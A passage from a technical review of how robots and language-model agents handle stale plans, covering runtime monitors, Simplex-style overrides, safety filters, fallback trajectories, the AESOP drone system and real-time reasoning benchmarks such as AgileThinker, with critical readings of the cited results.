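2. When the monitor invalidates the plan, stop at the next safe boundary, a point at which the robot can pause without making matters worse. Halfway through setting down a full cup is usually not such a point.
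3. Clear every queue that holds actions from the plan.
4. Cancel any request that the planner is still working on for the old plan, and ignore the reply if it arrives anyway.
5. Check a late plan against the newest observations before adopting it.
6. Limit how readily the system switches from one plan to another.

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-arm system that uses a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and returns text. The model proposes short batches of movements, such as "move forward by 12.2 millimetres", and ordinary control software carries them out. The same model also runs in the background as a monitor. In that role, it can request a stop but can't choose a movement.

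Suppose the arm has picked up the wrong object and the command to put it in the bowl is already in the queue. The monitor requests a stop, and the control software finishes the current movement and discards the rest of the batch. The interruption only prompts the system to check new images and measurements such as the width of the gripper. Depending on what it finds, the system moves on to the next subgoal, retries the current one or asks for a revised plan.

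The monitor's answers can also be out of date. If the monitor is still examining an image when an attempt ends, MotorMind doesn't wait for it and discards its late answer. Otherwise, a late answer of "wrong object" could stop the next attempt even if the arm is now holding the right one.

MotorMind stops only at the end of a movement, so a three-second movement can delay the stop by nearly three seconds. The method therefore needs short movements and is unsuitable for emergencies.

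In simulated tests where the object or its destination moved during the task, MotorMind had a 90% success rate on ten tasks, while the best of four other systems had 70%. On five tasks with objects on a moving conveyor, MotorMind had 80% and the best of the others had 40%. The simulation kept running while the model was computing, but the conveyor moved at only 1.5 millimetres per second. On a real robot arm, MotorMind succeeded in 98% of 60 trials when nobody interfered and 92% of another 60 when a person moved or replaced an object.

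These results don't show how much the interruptions helped. When Li and colleagues removed the system's ability to revise its plan, success on the standard simulated tasks fell from 66.7% to 36.7%, but their main component tests did not include a version without the monitor.

The delivery robot illustrates the fifth part of the procedure. At 10:02:00 it finds the door of room B shut and requests another way out from its planner. At 10:02:15 a colleague opens the door, and the robot drives through it into the corridor. At 10:02:40 the planner returns "leave by the side door", which would send the robot back into the room. The stamp shows that the plan is based on a snapshot from before the door opened. Checking the plan's first precondition, "robot in B", is enough to reject it. Age alone is a poor reason to reject a plan, because a 40-second-old plan is as good as a new one if all its assumptions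 still hold.

An agent may switch rapidly between two plans that are almost equally good. Suppose a robot is midway between two doors and estimates the route through each at about 40 seconds, give or take 3. Each new estimate may make the other door look slightly better, so the robot could keep turning round without reaching either. The usual remedy is to switch only if the new plan is better by a clear margin, such as 10 seconds, which has to cover the error in the estimates and the time lost in turning round. A minimum time between switches also helps. Neither limit should apply when the current plan has become impossible or dangerous.

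### Committing to a checked plan

Two recent systems commit to their plans for longer than earlier ones and do better, at least in worlds that change little. Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) present PACT in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*. PACT combines a fast policy trained by trial and error with a small language model that plans. They tested it on FrozenLake, a grid where the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The fast policy moves the agent while the language model works on a plan. If the policy becomes too uncertain, the agent waits for the plan, up to a time limit.

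PACT tests each plan in a simple simulation before using it. The agent has usually moved in the meantime, so the language model guides it one step at a time to the nearest reachable point on the planned route. From there, the agent follows the plan until it succeeds, fails or needs revision.

On slippery ice, where the agent doesn't always move in the direction it chose, PACT averaged 0.93 out of 1. The fast policy alone averaged 0.64. SayCan, which asks a language model about individual steps, averaged 0.53, although it relied on its model for about the same share of actions as PACT, just under 60%. Gavenski and colleagues attribute PACT's higher score to its commitment to a plan. That is plausible but unproven, because PACT also checks its plans in a hand-written simulation, and no test separated the effects of commitment and simulation.

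PACT's episodes on slippery ice averaged 9.5 steps with a spread of 1.9, which is shorter than its 10.0 steps on ordinary ice and identical to the fast policy's figures there. The match may be a coincidence, but it could be a copying error.

PACT used its planner more on slippery ice, whereas Labiosa and Hanna's agent planned less when its movements became unreliable. This is probably because PACT detects when it has left the planned route and returns to it or replans, which it did 2.85 times per episode on slippery ice. Labiosa and Hanna's agent follows its plan to the end without checking whether it is still on course, so each error carries over into the remaining steps. Committing to a long plan is safer if the agent can tell when it has gone off course.

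*ChunkAct* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robot arms controlled by a large language model. In an earlier system, the model chose operations one at a time, and only about a fifth of its calls moved the robot. Most of the rest looked things up in memory or examined the scene. ChunkAct lets the model start a whole routine, such as finding, grasping, carrying and releasing an object, with one call. The routine checks each stage before starting the next. If a stage fails, the routine stops and reports which stage failed and why. The model can then locate the object again, repeat the subgoal or return to choosing single operations.

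The success rate rose from 78.8% to 83.8%, while calls to the language model fell from 24.2 to 8.3 per task. When Xu and colleagues ran the routines without the language model, success dropped to 57.5%, so the remaining calls mattered a good deal. The tests changed the layout or the instruction only before the robot started working. A routine that checks for problems only at the end of each stage would be riskier around moving people.

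### Does replanning make coding agents worse?

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, studied commitment in agents that fix software faults. These agents have a fixed plan to find the fault, reproduce it, change the code and test the change. They usually go wrong by departing from the plan, for example by submitting an untested change, rather than because the world has changed.

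LivePlan checks each step against fixed rules before the agent carries it out. It blocks a step that skips a phase or continues a loop of repeated actions. If the agent has spent seven steps in a row in one phase, LivePlan lets it continue but adds advice. The longest run in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent solved the problem and 7.6 when it didn't. A long run is therefore only weak evidence of trouble, so advising the agent is more suitable than blocking the step.

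After an alarm, LivePlan has a stronger language model suggest only the next step. It waits at least five steps before consulting this model again, and after five blocks in a row it lets the agent proceed. The limit on blocks prevents a deadlock in a coding task, but it would be unacceptable in a monitor that keeps a robot from hitting people.

Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with other ways of helping the agent, including SAGE, which replaces the whole plan. They used three language models and Python problems from the test set SWE-bench Pro.

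| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| SAGE: new plan, then a second run | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Fixed advice after an alarm | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Stronger model's advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

The blog post *LivePlan and Online Corrective Steering* reports the SAGE result only for DeepSeek-V3, where success fell by 2.97 percentage points, and concludes that starting over usually makes things worse. The SAGE paper only partly supports this, since success also fell by 2.12 points with MiniMax-M2.5 but rose by 5.01 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

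The two losses, with DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2.5, may be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V3, SAGE failed on 26 problems that the agent had solved without help and solved 19 that it hadn't. With MiniMax-M2.5, it failed on 22 such problems and solved 16. Splits this uneven would often occur even if the new plan made no difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGE lost 12 problems and gained 28, which would happen by chance only about once in 60 comparisons.

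SAGE makes a new plan only after a run has finished, using the record of the run but not whether it succeeded, and then restarts the agent. The comparison therefore doesn't test replanning in response to an alarm. The blog post also describes SAGE as making a new plan when it detects drift, which is incorrect.

A new plan can do harm. In one case, SAGE's plan was to change a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never fixed the fault, although it had solved the same problem without help. Nothing checked that the file existed before the agent adopted the plan.

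LivePlan undid far fewer earlier successes, between 2 and 7 per model, and consulted the stronger model less often than the version that did so every five steps. Some of its advantage may be luck, because the same agent can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. When Liu and colleagues counted only the problems on which two runs without help gave the same result, LivePlan's gains fell to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, roughly three fifths of the original figures, but it was still the best method for all three models.

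## How can a fast layer take control in an emergency and keep the system safe while the planner thinks?

In an emergency, the reactive layer must start a fallback early enough for it to work, then keep the delivery robot safe until the planner responds, which may take 40 seconds.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for such an override is the Simplex architecture, which was already 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. It has three parts:

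- The advanced controller is capable but unproven. In a robot with a slow planner, it consists of the planner and the software that turns plans into motor commands.
- The baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to prove it safe. It carries out the fallback.
- The decision module checks the advanced controller's actions and switches to the baseline controller when necessary. Engineers verify this part too.

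Simplex doesn't require engineers to prove anything about the planner. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the planner. This makes Simplex attractive for planners built on large neural networks, which are very hard to verify. Simplex also addresses the complaint that higher layers in Brooks's robots displaced lower ones even when an emergency stop should have come first.

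*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching rule with two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy every safety limit, such as not touching anything. Recoverable states are the admissible states from which the baseline controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while the state is still recoverable, which may be well before the system breaks any limit.

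Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the measurement. The vehicle covers 3 metres during this delay and 10 metres while braking, so the switch must act while the obstacle is still at least 13 metres away.

| Distance to the obstacle when the switch acts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 13 m | No impact |
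| 12 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 10 m | 5.5 m/s |
| 5 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 3 m or less | 10 m/s |

At 12 metres the vehicle has not touched anything, but a collision is already certain. If the switch waits for an obvious sign of harm, such as an alarm from a proximity sensor with a range of 5 metres, braking makes almost no difference. Hobbs and colleagues give the more extreme case of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "don't hit the wall", but no controller can prevent the crash.

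The decision module also has to allow for the time until its next check. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle 13.5 metres away passes one check, but by the next it is 12.5 metres away and can't stop in time. A common remedy, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. In this example the margin is 1 metre, so the switch should act at 14 metres, or earlier if the planner might speed the vehicle up between checks.

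The calculation's accuracy depends on its braking figure. If a wet floor reduces braking to 4 m/s², as in the ModelPlex example, switching at 13 metres leads to an impact at 4.5 m/s. Engineers should therefore use the weakest braking they expect, although this makes the vehicle more cautious than necessary on a dry floor.

A formula can describe the recoverable region of a vehicle on a straight road, but working out the whole region in advance may be impractical for a drone or a robot arm. As an alternative, Hobbs and colleagues describe simulating the fallback from the current state during operation and checking that it stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe. This works better when the surroundings change, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the fallback gets longer.

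Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace the advance proof for the baseline controller, so even a neural network can serve as the baseline. Such a check may not finish in time, so it needs its own fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes versions that use a stored safe manoeuvre when this happens.

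### Altering an action as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the planner's action completely, while a safety filter changes it only as much as safety requires. For example, if the planner steers the robot too close to a person, the filter might turn the robot two more degrees without changing its speed.

Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which measures the safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The filter allows an action u if

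ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which the action changes the margin, and α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as less of it remains, reaching zero at the edge. Among the allowed actions, the filter chooses the one closest to the planner's, usually by minimising the squared difference between them.

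For the vehicle above, let h be the distance that will remain after the 0.3-second delay, minus the braking distance. At 10 m/s, h is the current distance minus 13 metres. With α(h) equal to h per second, the highest acceleration the filter allows is 5(h/v − 1) m/s². The table compares the filter with a Simplex switch when the planner asks for a constant speed of 10 m/s.

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Simplex switch | Safety filter |
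|---|---|---|---|
| 33 m | 20 m | No change | No change |
| 23 m | 10 m | No change | No change, but no speeding up |
| 18 m | 5 m | No change | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 2 m | No change | Brakes at 4 m/s² |
| 13 m | 0 m | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² |

The filter is gentler but interferes sooner. Doubling α would let the vehicle keep its speed until 18 metres, but it would then brake more sharply. The filter also makes the smallest change at each moment, which may not minimize the total disruption to the plan. For example, a robot that brakes a little for every passer-by may reach a door after it has closed. The runtime monitor therefore has to track these small changes, because any of them can make the plan stale.

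This example assumes that the vehicle holds its speed and the obstacle stands still during the delay. *Safety-Critical Control With Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to moving surroundings by predicting both the vehicle and its environment over the delay. If the obstacle were a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s, the gap would shrink by 4.5 metres instead of 3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

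The hard part is finding a suitable h. For example, distance to the obstacle isn't a valid barrier function for a vehicle with limited brakes. If the vehicle is approaching at 10 m/s from 1 metre away, the distance is positive, but no available action can keep it positive. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* also lists chattering, or rapid switching between commands, as a fault of safety filters, and describes Simplex as better suited to systems with little computing power.

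Ulus and Belta (2019) use a coarser method in *Reactive Control Meets Runtime Verification*. Their controller generates a set of short movements, and a monitor discards every movement that would break a rule, such as "avoid collisions" or "drive east in this corridor". The controller picks the best remaining movement, or brakes fully if there is none. This method needs no barrier function, but it can miss a safe movement that was not in the set.

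### Keeping a way out ready

Some vehicle planners attach a fallback to every trajectory before the vehicle starts to follow it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) gives each trajectory an intended part, which lasts until the next planning step, and a fail-safe part, which leads from there to a safe state. The vehicle adopts a new trajectory only if both parts pass a safety check. If either part fails, the planner gradually shifts the intended part towards the fail-safe one until the result passes. In the worst case, the vehicle follows the fail-safe part it checked one step earlier.

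*Fail-safe motion planning for online verification of autonomous vehicles using convex optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, describes how to compute motions of this type while the vehicle drives. Computers can solve convex optimization problems quickly and reliably, which matters because the vehicle's safety depends on the calculation.

The check has to consider what other people might do, as well as what they will probably do. The method in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) predicts everywhere other road users could be under worst-case assumptions and rejects any fail-safe trajectory that overlaps those areas. These areas grow quickly. A person moving at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 2 metres after one second and within 80 metres after 40. A planner that takes 40 seconds therefore can't supply fail-safe trajectories itself in a busy building, and a faster component has to renew them.

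The designer also has to decide how hard the fallback should brake. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but it lengthens the stopping distance, so the vehicle has to use the fallback more often.

A program called gatekeeper, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) introduced in a paper of the same name, sits between the planner and the low-level controller. Agrawal and Panagou (2025) set out its theory in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*. In each cycle, gatekeeper does the following:

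1. It takes the planner's trajectory up to some switching time and adds a fallback from that point on.
2. It simulates the combined trajectory and checks that it stays within the area known to be safe and ends in a "backup set", a group of states in which a simple controller can keep the system indefinitely.
3. It repeats this for other switching times. If any combination passes, it commits to the one that departs least from the planner's trajectory.
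4. If none passes, the system continues on the trajectory it committed to earlier.

Agrawal and Panagou prove that a trajectory that passes the check is safe for all future time, even though the check covers only a limited period. By the end of that period the system has reached the backup set, and the simple controller keeps it there.

This suits a slow planner because the system stays safe when the planner sends nothing. Suppose the delivery robot commits to driving down the corridor for six seconds and then stopping. If no new trajectory passes within six seconds, the robot stops without any further decision. However, the theory assumes that the planner's trajectory starts from the robot's current state. A plan that took 40 seconds to compute starts from an old state, so a faster component first has to turn it into a trajectory that starts from the current one.

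The proof also assumes that the area known to be safe stays safe. If a child steps onto the committed path, the old trajectory is no longer a safe fallback. A designer can guard against this with worst-case predictions or a separate emergency brake.

### Does it matter when the fallback starts?

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these methods. The first is a control barrier filter that calculates its margin by simulating the fallback. The second, model predictive shielding, checks at each step whether the fallback would still work after one more step of the planner's action, and switches to the fallback if it wouldn't. The third, gatekeeper, generalizes model predictive shielding by testing many switching times instead of one.

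In one simulated test, a robot had to reach the end of a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot could hide in a pocket at the side. In the other, a car drove along a five-lane road, and its fallback was to move into a designated empty lane.

| Method | Hallway: steps left to the planner | Hallway: reached the goal | Road: steps left to the planner |
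|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier filter with a simulated fallback | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. These methods intervened because starting the fallback immediately or one step later would have been unsafe, even though the robot could have safely carried on for a few seconds and started it then. On the road, they made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear.

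Kim and colleagues averaged only five trials per test, and Panagou co-wrote both this comparison and the gatekeeper paper. In the hallway, gatekeeper looked up to 22 seconds ahead (up to 10 for the planner's part and 12 for the fallback), and nobody can predict a pedestrian's movements for that long. Kim and colleagues note that with a short look-ahead, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. They also made gatekeeper faster by checking all the switching times in parallel, which cut the average computing time in the hallway from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds.

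### AESOP: keeping several fallbacks open

All of these methods assume that the fast layer knows which fallback to use. In an unusual situation, choosing one may require more understanding than the fast layer has. If a delivery drone finds its landing pad on fire, it might land in a field or a car park, and the better choice depends on what is happening in each place.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, leave this choice to an LLM and design the controller to allow for the time the LLM takes to respond. Their system, AESOP, has a fast stage and a slow stage.

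In the fast stage, an object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a small model turns this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. AESOP compares this embedding with stored embeddings from normal operation. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is the negative of the highest cosine similarity to any stored embedding. If none is similar enough, AESOP raises an alarm. On the drone's computer, the detector and the embedding model together took about 53 milliseconds.

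The alarm starts the slow stage. The LLM receives the description and decides whether the drone can continue or should go to one of several recovery regions, such as another landing site.

The controller has to keep these regions within reach while the LLM is working. Let K be the largest number of time steps the LLM may take, and T the number of steps the controller plans ahead, with T greater than K. At every step, the controller computes one trajectory towards the goal and one recovery trajectory for each region on offer. All of them start from the current state and respect the drone's limits, and each recovery trajectory ends in its region. Two more constraints tie the trajectories together:

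- The trajectory towards the goal and all the recovery trajectories have the same first action. After any single step towards the goal, the drone can therefore still reach the regions on offer.
- All the recovery trajectories have the same first K actions. The drone can carry these out before it knows which region the LLM will choose.

Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1 m/s and is 3 metres from a fork in the corridor, with a safe bay down each branch. It has to choose a branch within 3 seconds. If the LLM may take 4 seconds, the robot has to slow to an average of 0.75 m/s to keep both bays reachable. The slowdown follows from the requirement that the first K actions be the same, so nobody has to program it.

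After an alarm, the controller keeps the list of regions fixed and reduces both K and T by one at each step, so less time remains for the answer and the recovery. If the LLM decides that nothing is wrong, the drone speeds up again. Otherwise, the drone follows the chosen branch.

Sinha and colleagues prove three things about this arrangement. The drone never breaks its limits, at least one recovery region is always within reach, and if the LLM chooses a region, the drone is there within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays. The proof has four premises:

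- The controller can find a solution at the start.
- The LLM answers within K steps.
- The drone can remain in each recovery region indefinitely, as it can after landing.
- The drone moves exactly as the controller's model predicts.

The theorem holds even if the alarm or the LLM's choice is wrong. It doesn't guarantee that either will be right, or that the LLM will have more than one region to choose from.

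### Testing AESOP's perfect score

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment, and compared three controllers.

| Controller | Before and during the LLM's reasoning | Reached the region the LLM chose |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps no fallback ready and flies on towards the goal | 15% |
| Fallbacks that ignore latency | Keeps fallbacks ready but flies on until the LLM answers | 23% |
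| AESOP | Keeps the same fallbacks open for K steps | 100% |

The middle row shows that having fallbacks ready helped very little on its own, because the set of reachable regions changed while the LLM was working. By the time the LLM chose a region, the drone had often flown too far to reach it.

The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks. Sinha and colleagues say that AESOP succeeds "by design", since the simulation largely met the theorem's premises. The figure also measures only whether the drone reached the region the LLM chose, which could be the wrong one. The comparison left out the simplest alternative, stopping to hover at every alarm until the LLM answers.

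The simulation gave the LLM at most 1.5 seconds to answer, a figure taken from another group's work. When Sinha and colleagues timed LLMs for their own drone, the answers took much longer. A separate test measured how well the LLMs distinguished dangerous anomalies from harmless ones, using written descriptions of unusual scenes from an air taxi's flight.

| LLM, reasoning step by step | Average response time | Dangerous anomalies recognised | Harmless anomalies treated as dangerous |
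|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1 s | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 89% | 10% |

Most answers from either LLM would have arrived after the simulation's time limit. The faster LLM also misses nearly one in five dangerous anomalies, and the drone then continues towards the hazard even though all its fallbacks are still available.

For flights with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo and set K to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95% of 500 test queries. About one answer in twenty should therefore take longer than K and violate the theorem's assumption, although none did in the few flights they made. They don't specify what the drone should do if no answer arrives in time, so a designer needs to choose a default, such as going to the nearest region.

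In these trials, the drone avoided an occupied landing box and slowed down for an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground before continuing. The premise about exact movement failed at least once, when the drone made a small jump before landing. The model left out the cushion of air beneath a drone close to the ground, which pushed the drone upwards, and a gap in the tracking system's coverage added to the problem.

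With GPT-4, K would have to be about 25 seconds to cover 95% of answers, if response times follow a normal distribution. The controller on the real drone planned only 10 seconds ahead. Planning further ahead would need more computing, and few vehicles can keep several destinations within reach for 25 seconds without stopping or circling. AESOP's behaviour therefore becomes more like waiting in a safe place as the LLM gets slower.

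### Novelty is not danger

Like VLA-Corrector's mismatch score, AESOP's fast stage detects unusual scenes, not dangerous ones. The keyboard, for example, was new but harmless. A child running across a doorway is dangerous, but similar scenes may be common in the stored data, so the embedding model might not raise an alarm. AESOP therefore can't replace an ordinary collision check.

In most of the tests, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal operation, so the alarm flags about 5% of normal samples. With ten samples per second and independent errors, that would mean a false alarm every 2 seconds on average. If each one led to an 18.9-second wait for GPT-4, the drone would spend 90% of its time waiting. Correlated errors would make the alarms less frequent, but a 5% false-alarm rate per sample is still far too high for a slow LLM. The system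 also doesn't record which anomalies the LLM has dismissed, so the same keyboard can trigger another alarm.

The fast stage did well on the air-taxi descriptions, where the small embedding model classified 93% correctly and GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning 86%. It did worse in a driving simulation:

- The small model recognised only 69% of the anomalies. A much larger one recognised 95%, but it takes about a third of a second per sample.
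- These figures assume a perfect list of the objects in view. With the real object detector's output, the larger model's overall accuracy fell from about 94% to 70%.
- When the store held no recordings from the routes in the test, the larger model's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 19%. A version that compared images directly went from 5% to 57%.

These results are from 2024. Newer LLMs probably judge unusual scenes better, but they are not necessarily quicker. In the 2026 game tests by Pan, Li and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, the same as GPT-4 did here. Work on control has progressed faster. The gatekeeper studies of 2025 and 2026 provide a way to measure how far a fallback departs from the plan and a quicker way to find the latest safe moment to start the fallback. Neither method shortens the wait for an LLM or improves its judgement.

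### When the override itself goes wrong

An override can fail because its own information is out of date. If the fast layer checks the way to a safe bay against a map that is 2 seconds old, a person walking at 1.5 m/s may have moved 3 metres since the map was made and be standing in the bay. Many safety proofs do not account for this problem. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) assumes that the sensors work perfectly within their range, and Ulus and Belta assume that the robot always knows where nearby obstacles are. The method in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) guarantees a correct response to predictions, but the predictions must also be correct.

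The fast layer should record the time of each reading and treat every moving obstacle as larger by the distance it could have moved since then. If the readings stop, the robot should start braking while its last reading is still fairly recent.

The fast layer also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the planner and the decision module share a computer, the planner can stop the override by using up all the memory. Running the fast layer on separate hardware avoids this.

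Stopping is a good fallback only where it is safe to remain. In Kim and colleagues' hallway, the obstacle would have hit a robot that stopped in its way, so the fallback had to lead to the pocket. Hobbs and colleagues give a different safe end state for each type of machine: rest for a ground vehicle, a circular holding pattern for a fixed-wing aircraft, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A delivery robot that stops in a fire exit may block people's escape. Its designer could exclude such places from the backup set, so that the robot enters a fire exit only if it can get through or back out.

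Interrupting a manoeuvre can be more dangerous than finishing it. A car that brakes halfway through overtaking a lorry may end up beside it in the oncoming lane. The right fallback is to drop back early in the manoeuvre but to complete the pass later on, so the fast layer has to choose its fallback according to the phase of the manoeuvre.

Gatekeeper can approve a trajectory even if the fallback would fail during the first few seconds, as long as it would work later. This is how it avoided needless retreats in the hallway. But if something unexpected happens during those seconds, the robot has no fallback known to work. Model predictive shielding wouldn't have let the robot enter a state without one. Gatekeeper's approach is reasonable when the surroundings are predictable for those few seconds, but risky around people.

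Finally, the fast layer has to hand control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an unlatched override, which ends as soon as the system is back in a safe state, from a latched one, which lasts until a set condition holds. With an unlatched override, the robot may repeatedly brake for an obstacle, become safe and receive the planner's command to drive on. Rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). The paper's decision module therefore waits for a minimum "dwell time" before switching back, while the system settles under the baseline controller.

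With a slow planner, the monitor should check the old plan as it would a late one before the fast layer releases control, even if the system has settled down. The plan may have gone stale during the override. For example, if the delivery robot has backed 5 metres away from a spill, the next command in the old plan may assume that it is still at the door. If the plan fails the check, the robot should stay in its fallback until a new plan passes it.

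## How well do language-model agents cope when the world does not wait for them?

A fallback only keeps the robot safe until a new plan arrives, and in many newer systems the planner is an LLM. In tests where the environment keeps changing while the LLM reasons, strong models often do worse than simple, fast ones. Adding a fast component that acts in the meantime recovers much of the lost performance. It is less clear whether these agents can tell when a plan is out of date, because nearly all the tests measure only task performance.

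### How tests charge for thinking time

Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the test program by Wen and colleagues, measures time in tokens, the words or parts of words in which an LLM writes its reasoning and its answer. The game advances one step each time the model has generated a set number of tokens, such as 8,000, so the result doesn't depend on the speed of the computer.

Wen and colleagues checked this clock by timing two DeepSeek models through the company's online service. Running time rose almost exactly in line with the number of tokens, at about 0.047 seconds per token. At that speed, a car in these real-time games moves about once every six minutes when each step lasts 8,000 tokens. Even the fastest setting, 4,000 tokens, gives the agent about three minutes per move.

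The token clock leaves out the time the model needs to read its input, network delays and queues at a busy server. It also counts the same time per token for small and large models, although small models usually generate tokens faster. Wen and colleagues use it to compare agent designs built on the same models, and warn that comparisons between different models may be unfair.

*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead converts the time an agent takes to decide into simulator frames, at 30 frames per second. If a decision takes 4 seconds, the simulated world advances 120 frames before the agent acts. Scenes with fire or flooding last at most 1,500 frames, or 50 seconds, so a 4-second decision uses 8% of the maximum time.

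This method includes network and server delays, but the same model could then score worse on a day when its server is busy. The agent also stands still while the model computes, so the test can't measure the danger of moving on with an old plan, which AESOP's drone faced. For agents that reason in the background, Zheng and colleagues count only the time the agent is held up, not the total computing time.

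### AgileThinker's two threads

Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it eats apples that appear and vanish, and must not run into a wall or its own body. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner that follows its own script. Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times per setting, four times on each of eight game layouts, and scaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

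The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses one move per game step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and returns a series of moves. While the planning agent reasons, the game applies a default move.

AgileThinker runs both models in parallel. Its planning thread reasons about a snapshot of the game for as many steps as it needs. Towards the end of each step, the reactive thread receives the latest game state and whatever the planning thread has written so far, then chooses a move without having to wait for a finished plan.

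In one game of Snake, the reactive agent headed for the nearest apple and trapped itself. The planning agent worked out that the apple was a trap, but it was still reasoning about the board from two steps earlier, so the snake kept moving left. AgileThinker's reactive thread used the unfinished reasoning and turned towards a safer apple.

The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty. It includes a second planning agent, which writes a short program that reads the current state and picks each move.

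| Agent | 32,000 tokens per step | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Planning, list of moves | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Planning, program | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| AgileThinker | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Time pressure hurts the program less than the list of moves, presumably because the program checks the current state before every move and so relies on fewer assumptions that can fail. The program does worse than the list when there is plenty of time, because only Freeway has a simple solution that the model can write as code.

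Wen and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the games, at 8,000 tokens per step. From the easy games to the hard ones, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Speed alone is therefore not enough when a good move requires looking ahead.

AgileThinker still outperformed both single agents when its two threads had to take turns on the computing capacity of one, so its advantage doesn't come simply from running two models at once. It scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, while the better of the two single agents scored 0.32, 0.49 and 0.37. AgileThinker also kept its advantage when the games ran in real time, with a step every six minutes.

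AgileThinker's advantage over the reactive agent can disappear when steps are short. In Snake at 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent scored 0.48 and AgileThinker 0.42. With the later DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hard games, AgileThinker averaged 0.55 at 8,000 tokens per step, against the reactive agent's 0.42. At 4,000 tokens it averaged 0.39, slightly below the reactive agent. The planning thread probably hasn't written enough useful text by the time the agent has to move.

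The design also needs access to the planner's unfinished reasoning, which several commercial providers hide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reactive model could use only finished plans. With this restriction, the design scored 0.26 on Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.12 for the reactive agent and 0.05 for the planning agent.

AgileThinker's reactive model in effect also acts as a runtime monitor. It is instructed to follow the earlier strategy if the situation still matches that strategy's assumptions, and to adapt if it doesn't. Wen and colleagues did not score this judgement, and they do not report how often the earlier reasoning was stale or how often the model rightly rejected it. The scores could also have risen if the model ignored staleness but used helpful hints from the planner.

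### RRARA's staleness score

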